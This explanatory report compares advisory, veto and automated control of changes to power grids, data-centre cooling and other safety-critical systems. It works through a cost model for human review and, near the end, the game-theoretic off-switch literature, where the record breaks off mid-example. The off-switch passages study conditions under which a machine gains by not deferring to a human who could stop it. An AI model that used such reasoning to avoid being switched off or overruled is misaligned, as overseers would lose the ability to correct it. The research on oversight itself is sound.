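# Advisory and automated control of changes to safety-critical infrastructure

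## What is a change to safety-critical infrastructure, and who can carry it out?

Safety-critical infrastructure consists of large technical systems whose failure can injure or kill people: power grids, railways, air traffic networks, waterworks, the telephone systems that carry emergency calls, and industrial plants that handle dangerous materials. People change these systems while they are running. Engineers replace worn equipment and patch software, grid dispatchers switch lines in and out, and plant operators raise and lower pressures. Most of these changes go unnoticed, but a few go badly wrong. In November 2026, installing one router in Arkansas set off a nationwide ground stop, an order that holds aircraft at their departure airports (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

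Computers have been involved in changes to safety-critical infrastructure for decades. A computer can recommend a change for a person to approve or reject, or it can make the change itself. Designers and regulators have to choose between these arrangements, and their choice determines who can stop a mistake and when.

"Critical" infrastructure is a broader category than "safety-critical" infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) write in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that critical infrastructure in the European Union means the physical or virtual assets and systems essential to vital functions of society, including economic well-being. A 2022 EU directive lists 11 sectors, among them energy, transport and drinking water but also banking, finance and public administration. A bank whose payments stop for a day does real harm, but rarely the kind that a burst gas main does. The term "safety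 component" in the EU's 2024 AI Act is closer to "safety-critical", since it covers parts whose failure may endanger health, safety or property. A single company can have both safety-critical systems and other kinds. For example, a telephone operator's routing of emergency calls is safety-critical, but its billing software is not.

### Planned and operational changes

A *change* is any deliberate alteration of a running system's equipment, software, configuration, settings or switching state. The definition excludes breakdowns and storm damage, which aren't deliberate, and the building of new plant, which isn't yet running. It also excludes an automatic regulator's steady corrections, such as adjusting a steam valve every second to hold a boiler at its target pressure. Moving that target, which engineers call the setpoint, does count as a change.

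Engineers plan some changes days or months ahead, such as a router replacement, a software patch or a new signalling database (the file from which a train control system reads the track layout, speed limits and permitted routes). Operators make other changes as they run the system from hour to hour. A dispatcher disconnects a power line so that a crew can work on it, or a refinery operator lowers a setpoint because the composition of the incoming crude oil has changed. An operator may make many such operational changes in a shift. A second command usually reverses them, though it cannot, for example, recover gas that has already escaped.

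The two kinds of change depend on each other. A crew cannot replace a transformer until a dispatcher has switched it out of service, and an error in a signalling database can do no harm for weeks, until an operational command first relies on it.

### One change, from proposal to rollback

One example of a change to safety-critical infrastructure is replacing a router, a device that passes packets of data between networks, at a remote radio site that serves air traffic control. Such work is ordinary, and the US transportation secretary said that contractors had done it thousands of times on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) network, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Organisations divide the work differently, but it generally has six steps.

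Someone *proposes* the change, naming the equipment, the date and the reason, for example that the telephone company is about to withdraw the old copper line. Engineers *assess* it by checking what depends on the router, whether the new model works with the older models elsewhere in the network, and whether the backup line is healthy. They also decide which reading would be a reason to stop. A person with authority, preferably not the proposer, *approves* the change and schedules it. According to MeriTalk, work at remote FAA sites has typically taken place during the day, and maintenance at major air traffic control facilities generally at night.

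A technician then *executes* the change by connecting the new router and loading its configuration. To *verify* it, the technician or a distant control centre compares the network's behaviour with the assessment's predictions, checking whether the radar data arrive, how many packets are lost, and whether the neighbouring routers behave as before. If the comparison shows a problem, the last step is *rollback*, which returns the system to its state before the change. Here that means refitting the old router, which works only while the copper line is still live.

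Who does what at each step depends on the mode:

- In *manual mode* a person chooses the change and orders it, with no recommendation from a machine.
- In *advisory mode* the system recommends a change and nothing happens until a person approves it; the person may reject or alter the recommendation.
- In *veto mode* the system announces a change and carries it out unless a person stops it within a set time.
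- In *automated mode* the system decides on the change and carries it out without asking; a person may learn of it and may be able to intervene later.

The *operator* is the person responsible for approving, carrying out or supervising a change, whatever their job title. The table shows how the six steps divide between the operator and the system.

| Step | Manual | Advisory | Veto | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
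| Propose | Operator writes the change | System drafts it; operator may alter it | System drafts and announces it | System generates it |
| Assess | Operator studies and tests it | System predicts the effects; operator checks the prediction | System predicts the effects; operator can check until time runs out | System predicts the effects and compares them with set limits |
| Approve | Operator signs | Operator signs, or nothing happens | Operator's silence counts as consent | Nobody signs for the single case |
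| Execute | Operator acts, usually through a machine | Operator acts, or the system does after approval | System acts when time runs out | System acts at once |
| Verify | Operator reads the measurements | System flags deviations; operator judges them | System judges; operator can watch | System compares measurements with thresholds |
| Roll back | Operator reverses the change | System recommends reversal; operator orders it | System announces reversal and carries it out unless stopped | System reverses the change itself |

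The modes differ mainly in how a change is approved. If the operator has left the desk, a change in advisory mode cannot go ahead because it needs their approval, while a change in veto mode proceeds unless they stop it. Automated mode still involves some human approval, because a person approved the rule that the system follows, but they did so months or years earlier, without seeing the particular case.

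The person or machine that carries out a change is not always the one that decided on it. When a dispatcher in manual mode clicks on a screen to open a circuit breaker, a mechanism many kilometres away opens it. A planning program cannot lift a router into a rack, but it can choose the site, date and configuration and issue a work order. A human technician then carries out the program's decision.

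An *override* is a person's rejection, alteration or reversal of what the system recommends or does. In advisory mode, the operator only has to refuse the recommendation. In veto mode, the operator has to notice the proposed change, understand it and object before the time runs out. In automated mode, the operator often has to repair the result, because the change has already taken effect.

Real systems mix advisory and automated modes. A company may require a signature before every software patch but let the system roll the patch back automatically when error counts rise. The company is then using advisory mode for the patch and automated mode for the rollback, which is also a change.

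### Ten levels and four functions

The idea that control comes in degrees is older than most of the systems this report covers. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles whose arms and sensors a person operates from a distance. Moving such an arm directly is awkward over a slow link because the person must wait to see the result of each movement. It helps if a computer on the vehicle makes the fast corrections while the person gives occasional instructions and monitors the results. Engineers call this supervisory control, and control rooms for pipelines and water networks work in much the same way.

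Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways of dividing the work. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. The original table filled three pages. Most authors use a condensed version, shown roughly below with the corresponding mode beside each level.

| Level | What the computer does | Mode |
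|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Advisory |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Automated |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Automated |
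| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Automated |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Automated |

The lowest levels fit this division loosely. Level 2 is advisory only in a weak sense, because the operator gets a complete list of options with no recommendation. Level 1 hardly exists in a modern control room if it means that the person does everything by hand. A revised wording on PetroWiki, an online encyclopaedia of petroleum engineering, has the human do the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". Automated mode covers the top four levels, which differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards. That difference matters a lot for rollback, since nobody can reverse a change without knowing that it took place.

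*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a single level is too coarse to describe a whole system.

Separating the four functions is useful because they can be automated to different degrees, as in a grid control room. Instruments report voltages and power flows every few seconds, and software combines the readings into an estimate of the state of the whole network. Other software calculates what would happen if any one line failed. These steps run without anyone's approval. When the calculation shows a coming overload, a program may list the switching actions that would relieve it. The dispatcher picks one, and a remote breaker opens. Gathering and analysis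 are therefore automated, the software's role in the choice is advisory, and a machine performs the action on a person's order. In the same grid, a protective relay, a device that opens a breaker when it detects a short circuit, performs all four functions on its own in a fraction of a second. In network engineering, an engineer often decides alone on a new configuration, and a software tool then writes it to thousands of devices.

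The names of the modes therefore describe how an action is chosen and permitted. They don't specify how much automation comes before or after. Of the six steps, proposing and assessing a change involve gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action. Approval completes the choice, execution is the action, and verification starts the gathering and analysis again.

Advisory systems commonly automate the gathering and analysis of data, because no crew could read ten thousand measurements every few seconds. The dispatcher therefore judges the recommendation by a picture of the network that comes from the same software. If a sensor has failed or the stored network map is out of date, both the recommendation and the evidence for it can be wrong. Even a dispatcher with sound contrary evidence on another screen may follow the recommendation, a tendency that researchers call automation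 bias. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In this case, the dispatcher's job changes from working out switching actions to reviewing them.

Neither scheme predicts how well an arrangement will perform. Sheridan wrote that he and Verplank never intended the ten levels as guidance for design. Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objected to using a single dimension, on which more automation means less human control. He proposed two separate dimensions and argued that designers should seek high levels of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow researcher Kaber, agreed that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels and functions are a sound vocabulary for who may do what, but experiments and accident reports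 are needed to show what people do with that authority.

Recent writing on AI often uses different terms for these modes. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a human in the loop, whose approval the system must have, from a human on the loop, who watches a system that runs by itself and can interrupt it. A human in the loop is working in advisory mode, while a human on the loop may be working in veto mode or supervising automated mode. They add a human out of the loop, for tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, and a human in command, who sets the system's goals and limits. They would keep a human in the loop for restoring service and reconfiguring networks, where an error can do major harm. They base this allocation on existing literature and standards and report no trials of it.

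### Keeping a failed change small

The *blast radius* of a change is the part of the system that the change can damage if it fails. It can be far larger than the part the engineers changed, because a router at one site exchanges messages with routers at many others.

In a *staged rollout*, engineers make a change on a small part of the system first and extend it only if the measurements stay normal. The method assumes that trouble in the first part will show up in the measurements and will not spread to the rest before engineers check them.

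A *safety envelope* is a set of fixed limits that no change may exceed, enforced by something other than the system that chooses the change. Railway interlocking is a long-standing example. It prevents a signal from clearing for a route that conflicts with one already set, whether the request comes from a signaller or a planning program. Sharma and Pursiainen's summary of the AI Act's oversight measures includes built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. An envelope can apply in any mode. It is also a concrete way to apply Shneiderman's argument, because people can keep firm control of the limits while a machine acts quickly within them.

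### Where the evidence on failed changes comes from

The most detailed public accounts of failed changes come from cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. Their reports may give the faulty line of configuration and the exact minutes when it began to spread and when engineers withdrew it. However, most of their services are not safety-critical. They can also usually undo a mistake more easily than a plant can, because restoring a stored version of a program is easier than replacing a ruptured pressure vessel.

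Cloud companies can also try a change on a small fraction of their many near-identical machines. The FAA, by contrast, has 22 Air Route Traffic Control Centers, according to MeriTalk, and a chemical plant may have one reactor. Cloud reports are good evidence of how a mistake spreads through automated systems, but much weaker evidence of how often changes to a grid or a railway fail, or how long the damage lasts.

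## What differs when the same system advises and when it acts?

The most direct way to compare advisory and automated control is to study one controller that has run in both modes. Google's data-centre cooling comes close to this. In 2016 a program built by DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, began recommending cooling settings to plant operators. By late 2017 a successor was setting them directly, though Google did not announce this until August 2018. Cooling servers is not strictly safety-critical, because an overheated server seldom hurts anyone. But the chillers, pumps and cooling towers are ordinary industrial equipment, and controlling them means changing setpoints, as in a refinery.

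### One control cycle in each mode

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version, which used neural networks trained on stored readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the program from recommending settings that would take the plant outside its operating limits. According to *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018), managers then decided whether to apply each recommendation.

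*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But they said that carrying out its recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision", and asked whether they could have similar savings without the manual work. This account comes from the system's developers, who were also announcing their remedy for the problem.

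In the automated version, the program reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system checks the instructions against its own limits and carries them out. Operators no longer approve each action, but they write the safety constraints, can override the program's commands, and can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules.

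Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give far more detail on a close relative of this controller. They ran it at two sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Reinforcement learning is a method by which a program learns from the measured results of actions which action to choose next. Luo and colleagues call the program's outputs recommendations, but the building's control system carried them out without anyone's approval, so the trials were in automated mode. One cycle ran as follows:

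1. Every five minutes the program read 50 sensor values, such as water temperatures and flow rates.
2. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, leaving out any that broke fixed limits on the settings themselves.
3. Ten neural networks predicted the energy that each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and its effect on readings that had to stay within limits.
4. The program discarded combinations that came too close to a limit. For an upper limit $u$, a combination survived only if $\mu + \sigma \le u$, where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.2°F, a combination would pass if the networks differed by 0.5°F and fail if they differed by 1°F.
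5. From the survivors it usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but less certain one in order to learn from the result.
6. The building management system checked the chosen settings, altered them if necessary and passed them to the equipment.
7. If no combination survived, or if a reading broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount, control went back to the Sequence of Operations, the fixed rules that engineers had written for the plant.

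The building operator had to flip a switch before the program could take control, and Trane had to flip it again after anyone disabled the program by hand. An advisory version could use the same first five steps and then wait for a person.

Written limits matter much more in automated mode than in advisory mode, where an operator can apply unwritten limits case by case. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but could hardly list every unacceptable situation in advance. The list eventually ran to 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the readings. Some of them conflicted, leaving no permitted action in certain cycles. Others were tighter than the plant needed, which the team discovered when the old rules produced actions that the program was not permitted to take.

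An approver can also reject good settings. At one site, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. An operator who did not know about the miscalibration could reasonably have rejected 47°F as a mistake. But if a technician had recalibrated the sensor that morning, rejecting it would have been right, at least until the program had learned from new data.

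### Did the mode cause the savings?

The published savings are no evidence that human approval improves results, although they were larger when the system only advised. Evans and Gao reported 40% less energy for cooling from recommendations in 2016, while Gamble and Gao reported about 30% under direct control in 2018. The 2016 figure comes from a test at a live data centre in which the team turned the recommendations on and off, and Evans and Gao give it both as "up to 40 percent" and as a consistent 40%. The 2018 figure comes from comparing several data centres with their own past performance. Google had also confined the automated controller to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

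The 2018 account also reports that the improvement grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months of direct control. That growth came after the switch from advising to acting, so the switch cannot by itself explain it. Gamble and Gao credit additional data, and the number of training examples did rise from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. However, the two increases may have little to do with each other. The weather also changed, and one operator singled out the controller's use of winter conditions to produce colder water.

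Luo and colleagues designed a stronger test. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between their learning program and Trane's fixed rules, discarded the first two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. The program used 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They could not say why its advantage grew during the trial, but suggest that more data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for savings may have contributed. Both the program and the rules acted without approval, so the trial cannot show how an approval step would have helped or hurt.

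Even so, automated control could plausibly save more energy than advice because it produces better training data. Trane's rules tended to choose the same settings repeatedly, so the records could not show what different settings would have done. Networks trained on those records often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather. Luo and colleagues got better results by training only on data from periods when their program was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the rules. A program that acts every five minutes and occasionally experiments collects varied data quickly. An advisory program could also collect varied data if operators approved enough unusual settings, but it would take longer.

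Better models probably produced much of the growth in savings, and direct control probably helped to produce those models. To isolate the effect of direct control, Google would have had to run the same model under the same limits at the same site, with human approval on some days and without it on others. DeepMind reports no such trial in either of its accounts.

One of the two building trials ended in November 2021, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses their results as its case for commercial cooling, describing them as two field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". The survey does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because the controller may have used predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a model of the plant. However, Luo and colleagues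 write that their core algorithm is similar to Google's. Which method Google used matters for the argument about data, because a controller that experiments to learn gains more from acting than one that only calculates.

### Automatic control on the French grid

Predictive control already acts without approval on parts of the French power grid. RTE, the company that runs the high-voltage network, is installing local controllers called NAZA, for "new zonal adaptive automata". Each covers about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kilovolt lines, where wind and solar farms sometimes produce more than the lines can carry. RTE (2025) explains that it now builds less network than rare peaks would require and pays producers for the output it tells them to cut. As these cuts become more frequent, control rooms have to work differently, and RTE's technical solution is to use automata that can reduce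 output across a whole zone.

*Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018) describes a control loop for a zone in western France and tests it in simulation. The controller measures the power flow and temperature of the lines, calculates how to use a battery and how far to cut generation at two sites, applies those settings and measures again. In a related design, *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, RTE's local controller sends orders every five seconds. It has no forecasts, so it cannot act ahead of an overload. A higher-level scheduler calculates the effects of possible equipment failures and prepares the battery in advance.

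*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) places the automaton between two other layers in the finished system. The control room, in the layer above, plans from minutes to days ahead and fixes the set-points that the automaton follows. Protective equipment in the substations, in the layer below, reacts within milliseconds. People keep the slower decisions, and the automaton makes the corrections that fall between these two timescales.

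RTE had 3 of these automata at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, according to *Développement d’un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator, CRE. CRE's targets for 2025 to 2028 would add another 50. CRE reports that RTE's policy of building for less than the peak saved about €1.8 billion of investment between 2021 and 2024, while the cuts in output cost about €15 million a year. Those savings come from the whole policy, and the automata are only one part of it. The automata can cut output only from plants with remote-control equipment, which most small solar installations lack. CRE found that in some places the controllable plants were no longer enough to relieve the overloads.

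The automata also depend on communications, because they read measurements and send orders over RTE's existing telecontrol network. In *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems*, Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun (2026) built simulators of the grid, the telecontrol network and the controller to see how the system performs when messages fail.

For slower decisions, grid operators are also trying AI as an adviser. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company. The tool offers a range of possible actions, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. The aim is to keep operators from relying on it too much or too little.

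Their paper comes from AI4REALNET, a European project that may eventually supply the missing comparison. The project is developing AI for electricity, railways and air traffic at three levels: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, its report to the European Commission for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. The reported results cover algorithms and simulators and include no figures comparing the three levels. In February 2026 the code was still being tested, and the project planned to integrate the components at RTE in April (AI4REALNET, 2026). The project runs until March 2027, according to the University of Kassel.

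### What each mode gains and gives up

A system can make adjustments far more often when it acts than when it advises. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If an operator needed two minutes to review each one, the reviews would take more than three hours. At RTE's five-second interval there would be 5,760 decisions, too many for anyone to review individually. An advisory system therefore has to recommend fewer and larger changes, or let the operator approve a plan that covers several hours.

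Removing approvals also changes the operator's work. Someone still has to maintain the limits, watch for faulty sensors and decide when to switch the controller off. Luo and colleagues discovered some data faults only by monitoring their program closely or by noticing that the plant had removed it from control. Operators who rarely choose settings may also lose the skill of choosing them.

Delay matters because a recommendation gives the best action for the plant's state at the time of the sensor readings. The program in the building trials predicted conditions 15 minutes ahead. If an operator had taken 20 minutes to approve its settings, they would have taken effect after the predicted period had ended. A 20-minute wait would hardly matter for a setpoint that changes once a day.

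The two modes also leave different records of the controller's errors. In advisory mode, each rejection signals a possible error before any equipment has moved, and the operator can add a reason. But nobody learns what the rejected setting would have done, so the record cannot show whether the operator or the program was right. In automated mode, every action has a measured result, but the bad actions affect the plant. The record also does not show what a person would have chosen or how the plant would have performed under the old rules. Luo and colleagues measured performance under the old rules by returning the plant to them every other day, which meant giving up the savings on those days.

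## When does a human check lower the risk of a change?

A human check prevents harm when the operator rejects a bad change. But the operator also spends time on every recommendation and sometimes rejects a good one. A short calculation shows when the harm prevented outweighs these drawbacks.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They weigh misses and false alarms by how serious their consequences are and by how likely a failure is. The same reasoning applies to a person who reviews a machine's recommendations.

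### Weighing catches against false rejections

Suppose that a system would carry out all its recommendations if nobody reviewed them. The calculation needs six quantities:

- $q$, the share of recommendations that are bad
- $d$, the catch rate, which is the share of bad recommendations that the operator rejects
- $f$, the false rejection rate, which is the share of good recommendations that the operator rejects
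- $H$, the harm that a bad change does
- $C$, the cost of rejecting a good change
- $r$, the cost of one review, including the operator's time and the delay

Without a check, the expected loss per recommendation is $qH$. With a check there are three losses. The bad changes that the operator misses cost $q(1-d)H$, the good changes that the operator rejects cost $(1-q)fC$, and the review itself costs $r$. The check lowers the total loss when

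$$qH > q(1-d)H + (1-q)fC + r.$$

Subtracting $q(1-d)H$ from both sides gives

$$q\,d\,H > (1-q)\,f\,C + r.$$

The left side is the harm that the operator prevents, and the right side is what the check costs.

Estimating $d$ and $f$ requires a record of how reviews turn out. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) lists four outcomes for people who review the output of software that reads invoices and bank statements. The reviewer may correct a machine error, accept one, needlessly change a correct output, or pass an unclear case to someone else. The first two outcomes give the catch rate, and the third is a false rejection.

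An auditor can check a reviewer's decision on an invoice by looking at the document again, but a rejected switching action on a power grid leaves no result to check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, suggests planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. It also gives a simpler warning sign. An operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not really reviewing its decisions.

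### Three illustrative cases

The three cases below all use $H = 100$, $C = 5$ and $r = 0.1$, in arbitrary units. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| | (a) Alert reviewer | (b) Better machine, less alert reviewer | (c) Reviewer with a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad recommendations, $q$ | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Catch rate, $d$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| False rejection rate, $f$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
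| Harm prevented per recommendation | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Cost of the check per recommendation | 0.199 | 0.2 | 1.585 |
| Net effect over 1,000 recommendations | Saves 401 | Loses 180 | Loses 985 |

In case (a), out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator stops 6 of the 10 bad changes and also about 20 good ones. Roughly three-quarters of the rejections are therefore mistakes, but the check still helps because a bad change does 20 times as much damage as rejecting a good one.

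In case (b) the machine makes a tenth as many errors, and the operator, who now sees one bad recommendation in a thousand, catches only a fifth of them. The check prevents 0.02 units of harm, which is less than its cost of 0.2. The better machine alone would make the check not worthwhile, because an operator who still caught 60% of the errors would prevent only 0.06 units. The less alert operator would be worth having only if a bad change did about 1,000 units of harm instead of 100.

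The system in case (b) would be safer than the one in case (a) even without the check. The better machine with no reviewer loses 0.1 per recommendation, compared with about 0.6 for the worse machine with an alert reviewer.

In case (c), the operator's overrides do more harm than good. The operator catches as many bad changes as in case (a) but has a wrong model of the plant, perhaps because a diagram still shows a valve that engineers removed years ago, and so rejects 297 of the 990 good changes. With the other values unchanged, the check stops being worthwhile once $f$ exceeds about 10%. This case may understate the harm, because a wrong model would probably lower the catch rate too.

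All three cases assume that refusing a good change does little harm. This assumption is reasonable for a software patch that can wait a week, but not for a switching action that would have relieved an overloaded line. In case (a), the check is no longer worthwhile if $C$ rises above about 25.

An operator can usually catch more bad changes by rejecting anything doubtful, but this also raises the false rejection rate $f$. At $q = 1\%$, raising the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.9 is worthwhile if $f$ rises by less than about 6 percentage points. At $q = 0.1\%$, the limit is about 0.6 points. An operator who wants the best overall result should therefore become more lenient as the machine improves, although this may look like inattention in the records.

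In advisory mode, an absent operator effectively rejects every recommendation, so $d$ and $f$ both equal 1. With the values of $q$, $H$ and $C$ from case (a), this prevents 1 unit of harm per recommendation and causes 4.95 units. In veto mode, every recommended change goes ahead, as if there were no check.

The inequality compares reviewing the recommendations with carrying them all out, but the operator could also ignore the machine. A human check can make using a mediocre machine better than using none. If $C$ is the whole benefit of a good change, a machine with $q$ above about 4.8% does more harm than good without a reviewer. At $q = 10\%$, it would lose 5.5 units per recommendation without a reviewer but gain 0.31 with the reviewer from case (a).

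### How much to review

The calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, but it may depend on how many recommendations the operator has to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard program that either allows an AI agent's action or sends it to a person for review. In this model, the reviewer becomes less reliable as the number of cases grows, so a stricter guard weakens the human check by sending more cases.

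Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recommendations are bad. An operator who reviews all of them might tire and catch only 30% of the bad ones, which is 3. If a risk score can pick out 200 recommendations that include 8 of the bad ones, an operator who reviews only those and catches 60% of the 8 will stop about 5. Reviewing a fifth as many recommendations then prevents more harm.

According to *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), review priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much it matters and how much effort the review takes, so the riskiest recommendations are not always the best ones to review. A change to an unfamiliar device may be very likely to fail, but if the system can reverse it within seconds, an hour of an engineer's time may do more good elsewhere. In the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk and ranking by review value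 nearly tied on one measure when reviewers could see 20% of the outputs, but ranking by review value did better on another. That result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

Plans for human review can also depend heavily on an untested assumption about how often reviewers catch errors. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of an AI agent's cases a company must send to people to reach a required level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

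### When two checks miss the same errors

Organisations often put an automatic test before the human review. If the test misses 10% of bad changes and the reviewer misses 40%, then 4% get past both only if the two checks miss errors independently, meaning that the reviewer is as likely to miss a bad change that the test missed as one that it caught.

The general rule is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{test misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses, given that the test missed}).$$

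Suppose the test and the reviewer both rely on the same faulty records, such as a network map that shows a backup line where there is none. The test passes a change that depends on the backup line, and the reviewer consults the map and approves it too. If the test misses 10% of bad changes and the reviewer misses 90% of those, then $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$ of bad changes get through, more than twice as many as the earlier multiplication gave.

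The reviewer's overall score doesn't measure how well they catch errors that pass the test. A reviewer can miss 90% of those errors and still miss only 40% of all errors, by catching about two-thirds of the ones that the test also finds. Those catches don't lower the risk, because the test would have stopped those changes anyway.

In the inequality, $d$ must therefore be the catch rate for the bad changes that reach the reviewer, which in this example is 0.1 instead of 0.6. With the other values from case (a), the check now prevents 0.1 units of harm per recommendation and still adds 0.199. An organisation that measures its reviewers with planted faults should plant faults that its tests cannot detect, or it will overestimate what the reviewers contribute.

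The reviewer and the test can also miss fewer of the same bad changes than chance would predict. If the test misses 10% of bad changes, and a reviewer who looks for what the test cannot detect misses only 10% of those, 1% get through. The reviewer can do this by using separate evidence, for example by telephoning the crew at the site instead of checking the map again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This keeps the recommendation from influencing the judgement, but it does not help if both depend on the same bad data.

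### The off-switch game

The inequality applies to an organisation deciding whether to employ a reviewer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a similar choice for a machine that aims to serve a person, which is whether to let that person stop it.

In one game-theoretic model, a machine has one possible action, whose value to the human, $U$, is uncertain to the machine. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows $U$, either allows the action or switches the machine off.

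A fully rational, informed human allows an action when its value, $U$, is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Deferring to that human is therefore worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$, where $E$ is the average over everything that might be true. The machine alone can achieve at most $\max(E[U], 0)$, which is never larger. Deferring therefore never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the action might be either good or bad.

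For example, suppose a change has a 99% chance of being worth 5 and a 1% chance of being worth −100. Acting alone is worth 3.95 on average. Waiting for a free review by someone who catches every bad change and rejects no good ones is worth 4.95. The difference is 1, which is $qH$, the amount the inequality gives for such a review. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value, because the machine learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive.

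The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. To study this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the machine's uncertainty about $U$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The human allows the action with probability $\pi(U)$. The advantage of waiting over the machine's best choice alone is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, which measures how strongly the human's decision depends on the real value of the action. A correction is a decision that overrules what the machine would have chosen alone. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the human overruled it at random. A machine that is nearly certain therefore gains little from a human whose decisions hardly depend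 on $U$, and may lose by waiting. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The inequality at the start of the section follows from the game without any assumption of a normal distribution. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed any distribution of $U$ and any pattern of human error. They found that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. In the notation used above, asking is worth $(1-q)(1-f)C - q(1-d)H$, and acting is worth $(1-q)C - qH$. Asking is better when

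$$q\,d\,H > (1-q)\,f\,C,$$

which is the earlier condition with a free review. Wängberg and colleagues stress that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, so it applies to a setpoint or a software patch as well as to an off switch.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. This is unrealistic for a control room, where the program has thousands of sensor readings and the operator has just spoken to the crew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, having the machine always defer to the human can lower the expected value, even if the human is perfectly rational.

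One example is a program that deletes files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The deletion code suits one of these versions, and only the machine knows which. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
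| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

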